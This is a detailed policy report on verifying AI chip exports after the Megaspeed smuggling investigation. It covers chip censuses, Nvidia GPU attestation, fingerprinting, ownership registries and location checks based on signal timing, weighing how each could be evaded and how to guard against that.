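The Department of Justice (2026) described the investigation in a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November 2026. Commerce opened it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an on-site check and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

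The statement doesn't include what the agents saw, how many chips they checked or whether they switched any on. House Democrats have asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for records showing whether anyone halted the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). As of early December 2026, US prosecutors had not announced charges against Megaspeed, which denies smuggling.

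Singapore began a separate investigation in February 2025. Police and customs suspected that several companies, including Megaspeed, had made false declarations when buying servers. The servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence, but concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They issued a warning, and Singapore barred her from returning.

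Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged under oath at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but he said the company's immediate partners, including Megaspeed, were not diverting them. Nvidia staff sent to Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia had found no evidence of diversion. When senators pressed him, he added that some boxes of chips had not yet been installed and that Megaspeed had seemed not to want Nvidia's staff to look at some of them. According to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026), he testified that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, stopped shipments when he learned of this.

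Jensen Huang is not a neutral witness, because Nvidia earned billions of dollars from Megaspeed's purchases. But his remark about the boxes makes his company look worse, since it weakens the claim that the visits found nothing.

The value of "no evidence of diversion" depends on how likely the visits were to find any. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a tenth of Megaspeed's chips are gone. If Nvidia's staff made 22 random checks that together had an 80 percent chance of missing dummies, and found nothing wrong, she should lower her estimate only to about 44 percent. If they used a test with only a 10 percent chance of missing the problem, the same result should lower her estimate to about 9 percent.

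The unopened boxes matter more than the installed servers. Customers can see a server in a working rack respond to commands, and a meter records its electricity use. Neither check works on a sealed box, and prosecutors say Company-1 faked boxes in warehouses. Megaspeed may have kept the boxes closed only to protect another customer's goods or its own commercial secrets. Nvidia's staff could have resolved the doubt by opening them. Stopping sales limited any further losses but didn't reveal what the boxes contained.

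The US Commerce Department has since taken a similar precaution. It added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List because of concerns about diversion to China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 25 November 2026).

### What could a census of Megaspeed's chips settle?

On 12 November 2026, Megaspeed announced that it had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and independently verify its compliance practices, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A good census could at least establish whether the chips are there.

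The count would have to start from a list of the chips Megaspeed ought to have. The law firm can't learn that number by counting only what Megaspeed shows it. The serial numbers should come from Nvidia and the server makers, along with any records of returns and lawful resales. The counters can then look for each number and report any they can't find.

Checking every chip by hand would be slow. Megaspeed's roughly 136,000 GPUs, at eight per server, would fill about 17,000 servers. Twenty inspectors working eight hours a day, each spending ten minutes per server, would need about 18 days. In that time, someone could relabel a server that had already been counted and move it to a building the inspectors hadn't reached, so that it was counted twice. Software could do the check much faster, but Megaspeed's own systems could return false replies.

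A small random sample is enough to test the most serious suspicion, that the roughly 50,000 chips Nvidia's audit initially could not find are really gone. Those chips were about 37 percent of the total. If that many were missing, 22 reliable checks at random from Nvidia's list would fail to reveal the problem less than once in 20,000 times. One inspector could do this in a few days, including travel between sites. With the weak visual checks, the chance of missing the problem would be about 44 percent. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, so it matters a great deal whether its staff saw those 50,000 running or accepted documents about them.

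Larger samples would help find smaller losses. The census is most useful for identifying which chips are missing, since investigators could then look for those chips by number in China or ask the server maker where it sent them.

Even a perfect count would show only where the chips were that week, not where they had been in 2024 or would be in January. A smuggler with enough warning could bring some of them back before the count. Chips that another company bought for the same hidden owner wouldn't be on Megaspeed's list. The count also wouldn't show who had rented the chips or who had ultimately paid for them. A missing chip may not have been smuggled, because companies also lose track of hardware through repairs, resales and bad bookkeeping.

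Megaspeed is paying for the census, and a law firm's client can ordinarily decide whether to publish the findings. The result would be more convincing if BIS chose some of the servers for inspection and sent its own people to watch. If its chips are all in place, Megaspeed has a strong reason to agree, since a credible count would be its best argument for getting off the Entity List.

Even without Megaspeed's cooperation, Supermicro, Gigabyte and Nvidia could check whether they originally sold any of the nearly 400 servers that The New York Times found in Chinese loan filings, or the chips inside them, for Megaspeed's use. A match would show that at least those servers had left Megaspeed. If there were no matches, Megaspeed could still be missing other chips, but investigators would have to look elsewhere for the source of the 400 servers.

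## How does a chip prove its identity, and how far can the proof be trusted?

An inspector who reads labels, or text on the owner's screen, depends on the owner's honesty. Attestation lets her query the chip directly. The chip returns a signed report that identifies it and gives the state of its firmware, the low-level software that runs inside it. Nvidia built attestation for confidential computing, not for export controls. Confidential computing, which arrived with the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), lets a company that rents a GPU keep its data secret from the machine's owner. Before the company sends a private model or medical records, it can check that a genuine Nvidia GPU with unaltered firmware will receive them.

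That customer mainly needs to know that its GPU is genuine, but an export inspector has to tell one B200 from every other B200.

### A secret from the factory

A chip's identity starts with a number that the manufacturer puts into the silicon. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a key fused onto the GPU. The fuses are microscopic links that the factory can blow but nobody can restore, so the pattern of blown and intact fuses stores a number permanently.

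The most detailed outside account is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, worked out how the H100 starts up by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip. Each chip has its own device identity key. Only one small security processor inside the GPU can read the key, so the server's administrator never sees it.

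A signature made directly with this key would identify the chip but reveal nothing about its firmware. An open standard called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group, links the two. When a device powers on, its hardware takes the permanent secret *S* and computes a hash of the first piece of replaceable firmware *F*. A hash is a short digest that changes completely if even one bit of the input changes. The hardware then computes

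*K = H(S, hash(F))*

where *H* is a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. It passes *K* to the firmware and locks *S* away until the next restart. The firmware uses *K* to make its key pairs. If someone alters the firmware, *K* comes out different and the resulting keys no longer match the maker's certificate. An attacker who breaks into the firmware later can find *K* but not *S*.

Like Nvidia, the British AI chip maker Graphcore has worked on this. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) sets out a DICE-based design for the company's chips. One key pair identifies the card, and another, which depends on the firmware, is used to sign reports.

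The H100 works similarly. According to Gu and colleagues, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce an attestation key, which signs the reports. A firmware update can therefore change the attestation key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key and stays the same for the life of the chip. The identity key's own certificate is therefore the one to record for recognising a chip years later.

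### Five certificates

A checker who asks an H100 to identify itself gets a chain of five certificates. The key in each certificate verifies the signature on the one above it in this table.

| Certificate | What it vouches for | Where the checker gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The key that signs this chip's reports | The GPU |
| Device identity | This chip's permanent key | The GPU |
| Provisioner | The Nvidia authority that certifies individual chips | Nvidia's driver |
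| Model | An authority higher up, presumably one for each chip model | Nvidia's driver |
| Root | Nvidia's top-level key, which signs its own certificate | The checker's own copy |

The driver also supplies a copy of the root certificate, but the checking software replaces it with its own copy. Otherwise, someone who controlled the driver could supply a false root certificate and use it to certify forged chips.

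If Nvidia signed every chip's certificate with the root key, its most valuable secret would be in daily use. For a network switch tray, Nvidia avoids this by holding the two highest levels of signing authority centrally and giving each factory signing authorities of its own (NVIDIA, 2026). If GPU production follows the same pattern, a thief who stole one factory's signing key could certify fakes only until Nvidia withdrew that factory's certificate.

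### The challenge and the answer

The messages follow another open standard, SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), which makers of many kinds of hardware use. NVIDIA (2025) lists the SPDM commands that its networking and security devices accept, including requests for the certificates, for a signed reply to a challenge and for measurements of the firmware. Nvidia's GPUs also return their measurements through SPDM.

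The checker's computer picks a new random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the GPU. Nvidia's format uses a 32-byte nonce, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so an answer recorded from an earlier check has practically no chance of containing the right nonce.

The GPU puts the nonce in a report with 64 measurement records, each holding a hash of some part of the firmware or configuration. It signs the report with its attestation key. The checking software then goes through a long series of tests, which NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* sets out field by field. The ones that matter most to an inspector are these:

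- The certificates form an unbroken chain to Nvidia's root, and none has expired.
- Nvidia has not revoked any of them.
- The signature on the report is valid, and the nonce is the one she sent.
- The measurements match Nvidia's reference values for that version of the firmware and driver.

For the last test, the software downloads reference files that Nvidia publishes for each version. Nvidia signs these files too, so the software checks a second chain of certificates before relying on them. An example from the internet standards body IETF includes a file for version 535.104.05 of the driver for the GH100, the silicon in an H100. If a measurement differs from the published value, the chip is running something other than what Nvidia released.

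The software checks with an Nvidia server whether each certificate has been revoked. Intel runs a checking service that covers Nvidia GPUs, and in its sample result (Intel, 2026) the chips' own certificates expire on the last day of the year 9999. In practice, then, a chip's identity stays valid until Nvidia revokes it. Nvidia says its GPUs have no kill switches, so a revoked chip fails the check but can still do calculations for its owner.

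Genuine chips can also fail attestation. Some Hopper GPUs have a faulty memory channel, which a repair program permanently disables by blowing more fuses. The repaired GPU works normally, but its measurements change, and NVIDIA warned that such chips could fail attestation with certain driver versions. An inspector who treated every failure as fraud would wrongly accuse some owners of repaired chips. She should check which test failed, because a valid signature still identifies the chip even if its measurements don't match.

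### An inspector challenges server 4471

Suppose an inspector visits the Johor data center that should house server 4471 and its eight B200 modules. She has a list of the modules' device identifiers.

That list would take some work to produce, because server makers ordinarily record the serial numbers on the modules' labels, while a GPU check returns a separate identifier for each device. Nvidia's current list of fields for the check result doesn't include the printed serial number. Nvidia or the server maker would have to record which identifier belongs to which module before the server shipped. Without that record, the inspector could show that she had found eight genuine B200s, but not that they were the ones on the invoice.

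She starts the server from her own drive, unplugs its network cables and sends one nonce to all eight GPUs. She can save the signed answers and check them later against Nvidia's reference files and revocation records. Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs in one request, enough for the whole server, and returns details for each GPU and a single overall result. The table shows what she would find in five situations.

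| What is in the rack | Answers she receives | Overall result | Identifiers that match her list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server 4471, unchanged | Eight valid | Pass | 8 of 8 |
| A dummy without working GPUs | None, or text without a valid signature | No result, or fail | 0 of 8 |
| Another genuine B200 server with 4471's labels | Eight valid | Pass | 0 of 8 |
| Server 4471 with three modules swapped for other B200s | Eight valid | Pass | 5 of 8 |
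| Server 4471 with three modules removed | Five valid | Pass for those five | 5 of 8 |

The dummies that prosecutors say filled Company-1's warehouses would have failed this check immediately. Even a dummy that printed the right serial numbers would have failed, because it could not sign the nonce with a key that Nvidia had certified.

The relabelled server passes all of Nvidia's tests because it is a real server with real GPUs. The swapped modules pass too. The inspector can detect either problem only by checking against her list, so a tool that reports only "pass" would miss both. From the identifiers, she also learns which three modules are missing, so investigators can look for them elsewhere. The swap may have an innocent explanation, such as a repair, so she should ask for the paperwork before drawing conclusions.

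A dummy server with a hidden network connection would be harder to catch. It could forward the inspector's nonce to the real server 4471 in Shenzhen, whose eight GPUs would sign it, and show her the signatures a fraction of a second later. All eight would be valid and match her list. Unplugging the cables removes the easiest route, though someone could hide a radio in the case. She can also have the server run a heavy calculation while she watches a power meter, since a small computer with a radio can't draw 14 kilowatts unless the case also contains a very large heater.

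In an export inspection, the inspector or someone she trusts has to choose the nonce. An owner who could choose it could collect signed answers in advance, sell the server and hand over the answers one at a time. In one of Intel's options, the software on the customer's side generates the nonce, which is reasonable when a customer is checking a GPU for its own protection.

An on-site challenge takes about as long as any other test that requires switching a server on. Challenging servers over a network is much faster. At ten seconds per server, one after another, checking Megaspeed's roughly 17,000 servers would take about two days, compared with 18 days for twenty inspectors working by hand. However, remote inspectors can't unplug the network cable or use a power meter, so they have to rely on the timing of the answers to detect forwarding.

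*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests using serial numbers for a first screening and attestation of a powered-on chip as confirmation. This makes sense for site visits, where powering up every machine would take too long. In a data center whose servers are already running, attestation may well take less work than checking serial numbers.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

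Some companies that buy Nvidia's GPUs already want a daily check of this kind, though mostly for maintenance. Nvidia's free service, Fleet Intelligence, shows data center operators how hot, busy and healthy their GPUs are. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends readings to Nvidia's cloud, and the operator sees them on a dashboard.

According to Nvidia, the agent also collects signed measurements from each GPU and sends them to a verification service, which compares them with the reference values and returns a pass or fail. The check runs daily or whenever the operator requests it. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects.

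Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but it attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin. An operator with Hopper chips such as H100s or H200s gets temperature readings but no proof of identity. This is a serious gap for tracing, because most of the servers The New York Times found in Chinese loan filings contained H100s or H200s.

Hopper chips have the necessary hardware despite the gap. Intel's service attests H100s, and Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the procedure for one GPU as identical on Hopper and Blackwell. The obstacle is probably the operating mode, because Fleet Intelligence attests GPUs that are running normally, outside confidential computing mode, and Nvidia supports this only from Blackwell onwards. An operator could restart an H100 server in confidential mode for an inspection, if its main processor supports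 that mode, but few would want to do so every day.

Nvidia introduced its tracking software as optional, but on 30 November 2026 it said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, describes the aim as proving where the GPUs are. The software apparently remains optional for everyone else.

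The requirement fits Megaspeed's line of business well but some of the smugglers' fronts poorly, because Hao Global was an American company and Flying Tiger Tech said it was buying servers for its own use in Taiwan. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, while Megaspeed alone reportedly imported about 136,000.

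### What Nvidia can learn about a chip's country

Nvidia has confirmed that it can indicate the country in which a chip is operating. The company told the technology site Wccftech that it had demonstrated this "location verification technology" privately and was starting to offer it to customers, who could choose to install it. Avellar and Grunewald explain that the method uses communication delays between the chip and servers run by Nvidia, and was reportedly due to appear first on Blackwell chips.

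Nvidia also says that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology. The two statements are compatible because the chip doesn't report its position by itself. The estimate depends on software that the operator has installed, and if the operator removes it, Nvidia stops receiving information. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for locating chips by mobile network, makes the same criticism of Fleet Intelligence.

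Removing the agent leaves a trace because the GPU stops reporting. If Nvidia knows that a neocloud bought 8,000 GPUs and only 7,000 report, it can ask about the other 1,000. This works only if Nvidia has a reliable count of what each company should hold, which it may lack because many neoclouds buy through server makers. GPUs can also fail to report for ordinary reasons, such as a power cut, a failed network switch or a batch of servers waiting for installation.

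The place names on the dashboard are weaker evidence of location than the delays. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* tells operators to sort their machines into "compute zones", such as a data center or a country. A new machine starts as "Unassigned" until the operator picks a zone from a menu. A dishonest operator could assign a server in Shenzhen to a zone called Johor, and its GPUs would still pass the daily integrity check. The operator can also set how long the service keeps data, which is 365 days by default. The guide covers the ordinary product, and Nvidia may well impose stricter settings on the companies it now requires to enrol.

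Temperature and utilisation readings need caution too. Nvidia says the integrity evidence is signed, but does not say the same of these readings. Anyone with full control of a server could rewrite the agent to report any temperature they liked.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature doesn't show who owns a chip or where it is, so server 4471's GPUs would pass the same check after being sold or moved to Shenzhen. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that identity schemes in general don't show location. Linking a chip's identity to an owner or a place also requires ownership records and a location check.

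A chip also has to be running to prove its identity. Avellar and Grunewald note that chips can't answer challenges during shipping and warehousing, when much of the known diversion took place. The 74 Flying Tiger servers that allegedly reached China could have travelled the whole way without missing a check if nobody had switched them on and enrolled them first. Attestation also couldn't have revealed what was in the unopened boxes at Megaspeed.

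Anyone relying on the proof must, above all, trust the chip's maker. Nvidia puts the secret in the chip, signs the certificates, publishes the reference values and decides which certificates to revoke. If it certified a key stored in an ordinary computer, that computer would pass as a GPU. Nothing suggests that Nvidia has done this, and doing it would put a large business at risk. But the company earns money from the customers whose chips a government might want to check, and outsiders can't easily audit its work. Most of the relevant software is closed. Gu and colleagues couldn't determine for certain which of two processors in the GPU produces the report, because it was one according to an Nvidia conference talk and the other according to the company's patents.

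Using another company's checking service reduces reliance on Nvidia only a little. Intel offers one that verifies the GPU's answer without sending it to Nvidia, but it still needs Nvidia's reference files and revocation data. An inspector with a copy of Nvidia's root certificate can check the signatures without contacting Nvidia. Nvidia would then not learn which server she was inspecting, but she would still be trusting Nvidia to have certified the right keys.

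A second authority could help vouch for a chip's identity. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, its BlueField-3 networking processor can hold customers' certificate chains alongside the factory one. If GPUs allowed the same, a government or independent laboratory could test a chip before export and add its own certificate. NVIDIA would still have designed the circuit that keeps the key secret, but it could no longer create an acceptable identity alone. NVIDIA does not support certificates from anyone else on some of its other security controllers (NVIDIA, 2025), so adding a second authority would require a change of policy as well as engineering.

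The proof depends just as much on the key staying secret. Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. Nvidia's white paper excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats that confidential computing is meant to stop. That limit is sensible when the worry is a cloud company briefly spying on a tenant, but less so for smuggling, because a smuggler owns the hardware and has years to work on it.

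A smuggler who extracted a GPU's key could run the GPU in Shenzhen while an ordinary computer in Johor answered in its place, within the expected time. But every chip has its own key, so the smuggler would have to repeat the extraction for each one and risk ruining the chip. Hsu paid roughly $22,500 for each of his first H100s. If extracting a key cost anything close to that, buying through a shell company and never enrolling the chips would be a much cheaper way to avoid detection.

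### Identifying a GPU by its fingerprint

Tee and Happel propose identifying GPUs without a stored key. Chips of the same model differ slightly because manufacturing is imperfect, and a program can measure some of the differences. Someone records each chip's "fingerprint" before sale. Later, a server has the chip run the program again and compares the result with the record.

The program fingerprints a GPU using the order in which its processors reach a shared counter. A GPU contains many small processors (an H200 has 132), and one thread on each tries to read the counter and add one to it. The number each thread reads shows its place in the order. Small physical differences affect this order, and the results over many rounds form the fingerprint.

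If every run gave the same fingerprint, a cheat could record it and play it back. The program therefore takes a random number, called a seed, which determines which threads race and how long each one waits, so a new seed gives a new fingerprint. The checker has to record the fingerprints for many seeds in advance and use each seed only once.

Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 H200s rented through the cloud marketplace Vast.ai. They ran it ten times per seed on each GPU, using two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They used eight of every ten runs as the advance record and tried to match the other two against it. With a single run, they identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time. When they took the better match from a pair of runs, the rate was 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 98.5 to 100. In a smaller test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds,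 different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

These are good results for chips of the same model, which are hard to tell apart, but they come from only 24 chips. A database of 100,000 GPUs would hold more than 4,000 times as many wrong fingerprints that a noisy run could match by accident. An inspector has an easier task, because she already knows which GPU she should be testing and only needs to compare the fingerprint she measures with that GPU's record. She would still need to know how often another H200 could be mistaken for it, and a test of 24 chips can't establish a rate as low as one in 10,000.

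Recording enough fingerprints before sale would also take time. Suppose Nvidia wanted a fresh seed for every day of a chip's first five years and recorded eight runs per seed, as in the study. Each chip would need 1,825 seeds and 14,600 runs, which would take nearly 12 hours. Monthly checks would need only 60 seeds and about 23 minutes.

Tee and Happel did not test whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts, changes of temperature or years of use. If a fingerprint changed when a server moved to a hotter room, it would cause false alarms, and an auditor who learned to ignore them would also ignore a real substitution. It is also unknown whether a cheat could defeat the scheme by simulating a chip well enough to work out the answer in time without having the chip. Tee and Happel suggest keeping several different fingerprinting programs in reserve, so that a cheat who had beaten one could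 still be caught by another.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) gives some evidence on stability from a different method, which measures how long each small processor in a GPU takes to reach different parts of memory. On an RTX 5090, a gaming card, the pattern barely changed during six hours at full load. The program also distinguished this card from an RTX PRO 6000 without error. Because those are different products, the result doesn't show that the method can tell one RTX 5090 from another. The paper relies on earlier research for that claim.

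Other measurable signals can't identify individual chips. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses small rounding differences in calculations, which reveal a GPU's model but are the same for every GPU of that model. This could detect a cheap card passed off as an H200, but not the swap of one H200 for another by its owner.

Fingerprinting would be most useful for Hopper chips, which Fleet Intelligence does not attest, and as a second check on chips whose keys someone may have copied. Chips that Nvidia has already sold have no factory fingerprint to compare with, so an auditor could take the first fingerprints during a visit, after confirming by other means that the servers were the right ones. On later visits, she could tell whether the owner had swapped any GPUs.

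## How would chip identity be turned into a record of owner and place?

An auditor who identifies a GPU by its key or fingerprint needs a record to compare the result with. If the module came from server 4471, for example, the record must show which company should hold that server and in which building. BIS has parts of such a record. Avellar and Grunewald explain that licence applications and export filings give BIS quantities and end users, but these only total past shipments and don't show what is at a site today. Data center operators that BIS has approved in advance as "validated end users" must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but ordinary buyers don't have to.

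A complete system would need a registry that links each chip's public key to a holder and a site, and a procedure for updating the entry when someone sells the chip. The chips would also need to check in regularly, and the system would need a rule for chips that stop doing so.

### A registry and two signatures

In 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald works, described many of these pieces in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, including a registry much like the one CNAS proposed. To use public keys instead of serial numbers, the registry would need the certified keys from Nvidia and the server maker's record of which eight chips went into each server.

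An unsigned implementation plan with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, would link the keys to each chip's ownership history and require reports of resales. But if only the seller has to report, a company that has smuggled a server can falsely report selling it to an uninvolved firm. Requiring the buyer to sign too would prevent this, unless the seller controls the buyer.

A transfer could require signatures from both the seller and the buyer. The seller would use its company's private key to sign a short message listing the eight GPUs' public keys, the buyer, the new address and any export licence. When the server arrived, the buyer would challenge the eight GPUs to check that they were the ones listed, then sign the same message. The registry's software would check both signatures, confirm that the seller was the registered holder and change the entry. The seller would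 remain responsible for the server until the registry received the buyer's signature.

That last rule would fix much of the weakness of forward tracing, in which one unreported sale breaks the trail. If a sale went unreported, the last registered holder would still have to account for the server.

Someone still has to establish which company owns each signing key by checking company documents, directors and shareholders. A registry clerk would have no better way to detect a front company than a seller has today.

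### One server, two sales and a missed check-in

Suppose each chip is due to respond to the registry once a week, and the cloud company in Johor sells server 4471 to Sathorn Compute, a fictional company in Bangkok.

| Month | Event | Registered holder and site | Check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Server maker sells 4471 to the cloud company, and both sign | Cloud company, Johor | Weekly, all eight GPUs |
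| September | Cloud company agrees to sell it to Sathorn, signs and ships it | Cloud company, in transit for up to 21 days | None |
| October | Sathorn installs it in a data center, tests the GPUs and signs | Sathorn, Bangkok | Weekly, all eight GPUs |
| March | A week passes without an answer | Sathorn, Bangkok, overdue | None |

The resale is a re-export to Thailand, so under the November 2026 rule it ordinarily needs a BIS licence. The registry could reject any transfer without a licence number.

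A single missed check-in proves very little. A sensible rule might give Sathorn a week to explain, then require evidence such as an auditor's visit, and after a month treat the server as missing. Sellers would then have to stop supplying Sathorn, and the registry's staff would pass the eight keys to investigators. They would know which week the server last answered from Bangkok, so they could focus on freight and customs records from that time. By contrast, Gigabyte's records of the rack reportedly found in Shanghai stopped at a shipment about a year earlier.

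Suppose Sathorn was a shell from the beginning, like Rimba Compute, with money from a client in Shenzhen. It still bought the server and took delivery, so it signed truthfully as the new owner. The entries for owner and site were accurate until someone loaded the server onto a truck in March. If Sathorn also declared that it had no Chinese parent, that statement may have been false, but it cannot be checked with a chip's signature.

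The Shenzhen client could also leave the server in Bangkok and use it over the internet, and the check-ins would continue. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* cites this problem as a reason not to track chips. The objection is right about rental but weaker against physical smuggling, where a registry would limit how often a front company could be used. Company-1 allegedly kept buying for two years while its servers went to China. If those servers had been enrolled and then stopped checking in, Supermicro would have had a reason to stop selling to Company-1 after the first few shipments.

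IAPS compares chip checks with those on mobile phones. Every phone transmits an identification number when it joins a network, and the operator can refuse a number that has been reported stolen. A phone is much less useful without a network, but a GPU in Shenzhen can train models without any connection outside the building. Its new holder therefore loses nothing by ignoring the checks, so any penalty has to fall on the company that last signed for the chip.

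### How far away can a chip be?

A weekly signature doesn't show where server 4471 is, so the check-in also has to limit where the chip can be.

Satellite positioning is unreliable here because data center walls block the weak signals, and IAPS cites researchers who built equipment to fake them for about $200. Internet addresses are also easy to disguise. IAPS therefore favours timing the chip's reply. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The main processor in the chip's own server passes the number to the GPU and sends the GPU's signed answer back.

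Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. In a round trip they cover the distance twice. If the answer arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip is therefore at most

*½ × t × 200 = 100t* km

away. A 5-millisecond reply to a landmark in Singapore puts the chip within 500 km. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be in China. It could be in Singapore, Johor or Kuala Lumpur, and the timing doesn't show which.

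The required reply time depends on the landmark's distance from China. The table gives approximate limits, with distances measured to the mainland or Hainan. The last column uses the speed of light in a vacuum, the fastest any signal can travel.

| Landmark | Distance to China | Reply must arrive within (fibre) | Reply must arrive within (vacuum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,950 km | 19 ms | 13 ms |
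| Bangkok | 820 km | 8 ms | 5 ms |
| Taipei | 170 km | 1.7 ms | 1.1 ms |

A chip in Johor should easily meet the Singapore limit. A chip in southern Taiwan is farther from Taipei than the Chinese coast is, so it could not meet the Taipei limit and would need a closer landmark.

IAPS worked through an example with real network times. Signals between data centers in Tokyo and Osaka took 4.665 ms one way, which put the Tokyo machine within 933 km of Osaka and made a location in China implausible. Signals from Shanghai to Osaka took 24.24 ms, which put the Shanghai machine within 4,848 km of Osaka. That range includes much of East Asia, so the timing couldn't rule out China, and an investigator would have reason to investigate further. Both limits were more than twice the real distance because internet traffic rarely takes a straight line.

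### Relays, detours and private cables

If a computer in Johor forwards the Singapore landmark's messages to the real GPUs in Shenzhen, it has to wait for their signed answer. Singapore and Shenzhen are about 2,600 km apart, so the round trip through fibre takes at least 26 ms. Any relay adds distance or processing time, so it can make a chip seem farther from the landmark than it is, but not closer.

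A slow reply may therefore mean that the chip is far away, that its owner is delaying the answer on purpose, or that the network is sending traffic on a detour. IAPS found an average delay of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is roughly nine times as far away. It proposes treating the location of a chip that replies slowly as unconfirmed. The owner then has to show where the chip is in another way, and gains nothing by adding delay.

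This works only with the physical limit on signal speed. Many systems for locating computers use a tighter limit based on how slowly ordinary traffic travels, and a private cable can defeat them. Suppose measurements around Bangkok suggest that ordinary traffic covers at most 60 km per millisecond of round trip. A chip 820 km away, across the Chinese border, could answer over a direct private fibre in 8.2 ms. The system would wrongly place it within about 490 km, while the physical limit would place it within 820 km.

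IAPS estimates that leasing unused fibre costs between $100 and $1,500 per mile per month. At those rates, a line from Shenzhen to Singapore would cost at least $160,000 a month, and a reply sent over it would still take more than 19 ms.

Radio or laser links can be faster than fibre, since light travels faster through air or space than through glass. Inspectors concerned about this can assume signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, which allows 150 km of distance for each millisecond of round-trip time. IAPS's experiments suggest that this stricter rule might fail to clear chips that are where their owners say they are more than half the time, even when the chips are fairly close to a landmark.

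The measured time also includes the time the GPU takes to sign its answer. If signing takes 20 ms, a chip next door to the landmark could appear to be as far as 2,000 km away. The landmark's operator could subtract the 20 ms, but a smuggler who made the chip sign in 10 ms could then keep it up to 1,000 km farther away than it appeared.

The limit fails if someone has extracted the key and put it in a decoy in Johor. The fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose would remove the need for a key, but each run takes about 2.9 seconds. They warn that a cheat might speed up the program, for example by running the chip faster than its rated speed. A 1 percent speedup would save 29 ms, more than enough for a signal to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back. Timing a quick signature and checking the fingerprint separately doesn't solve this, because the decoy could provide the signature while the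 distant GPU provides the fingerprint.

A corrupt or hacked landmark could also report a fast reply that never happened, so the registry could require fast replies from two landmarks under separate control. Chinese authorities could most easily tamper with landmarks inside China, but a system that only has to confirm that chips are outside China doesn't need landmarks there.

### Prototypes and tests on real GPUs

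Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, using Google cloud servers as landmarks, according to Transformer. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary.

In June 2026, Alpay and Alpay timed replies from a rented machine with a B200 GPU to a worldwide network of volunteer-run probes. The nearest probe got a reply in 0.79 ms, which put the machine within 79 km of it. Together, 168 probes placed the machine within 44 km of the data center the provider had named and ruled out all 11 decoy cities. For a rented machine with an older V100, 167 probes gave a distance of 270 km and also ruled out all 11 decoys. The difference came from the probes' positions, since the nearest useful probe could only place the V100 within 298 km of itself.

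A cruder test shows why coverage matters. Alpay and Alpay measured from a rented machine in Sofia to 30 landmarks and could only place it within a circle of radius 3,168 km. The circle excluded distant cities such as Singapore and New York but not Reykjavik.

They also had to discard one of the B200's 169 replies. A probe registered far from the data center reported a time of less than a millisecond, which is too short for a signal to travel that far, so its registered location was presumably wrong. Inspectors relying on that probe alone would have confidently put the B200 in the wrong place. A registry would have to verify the locations of its probes as carefully as it checks the chips.

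These tests did not link the measured location to a particular chip, which export control requires. The timed reply came from an open network port on the host computer, and no chip key signed it. The result therefore shows that a computer was near the data center, but the GPU could in principle have been elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay argue that the GPU's fingerprint solves this problem, but they measured the fingerprint separately from the timed reply, so the two didn't have to come from the same place.

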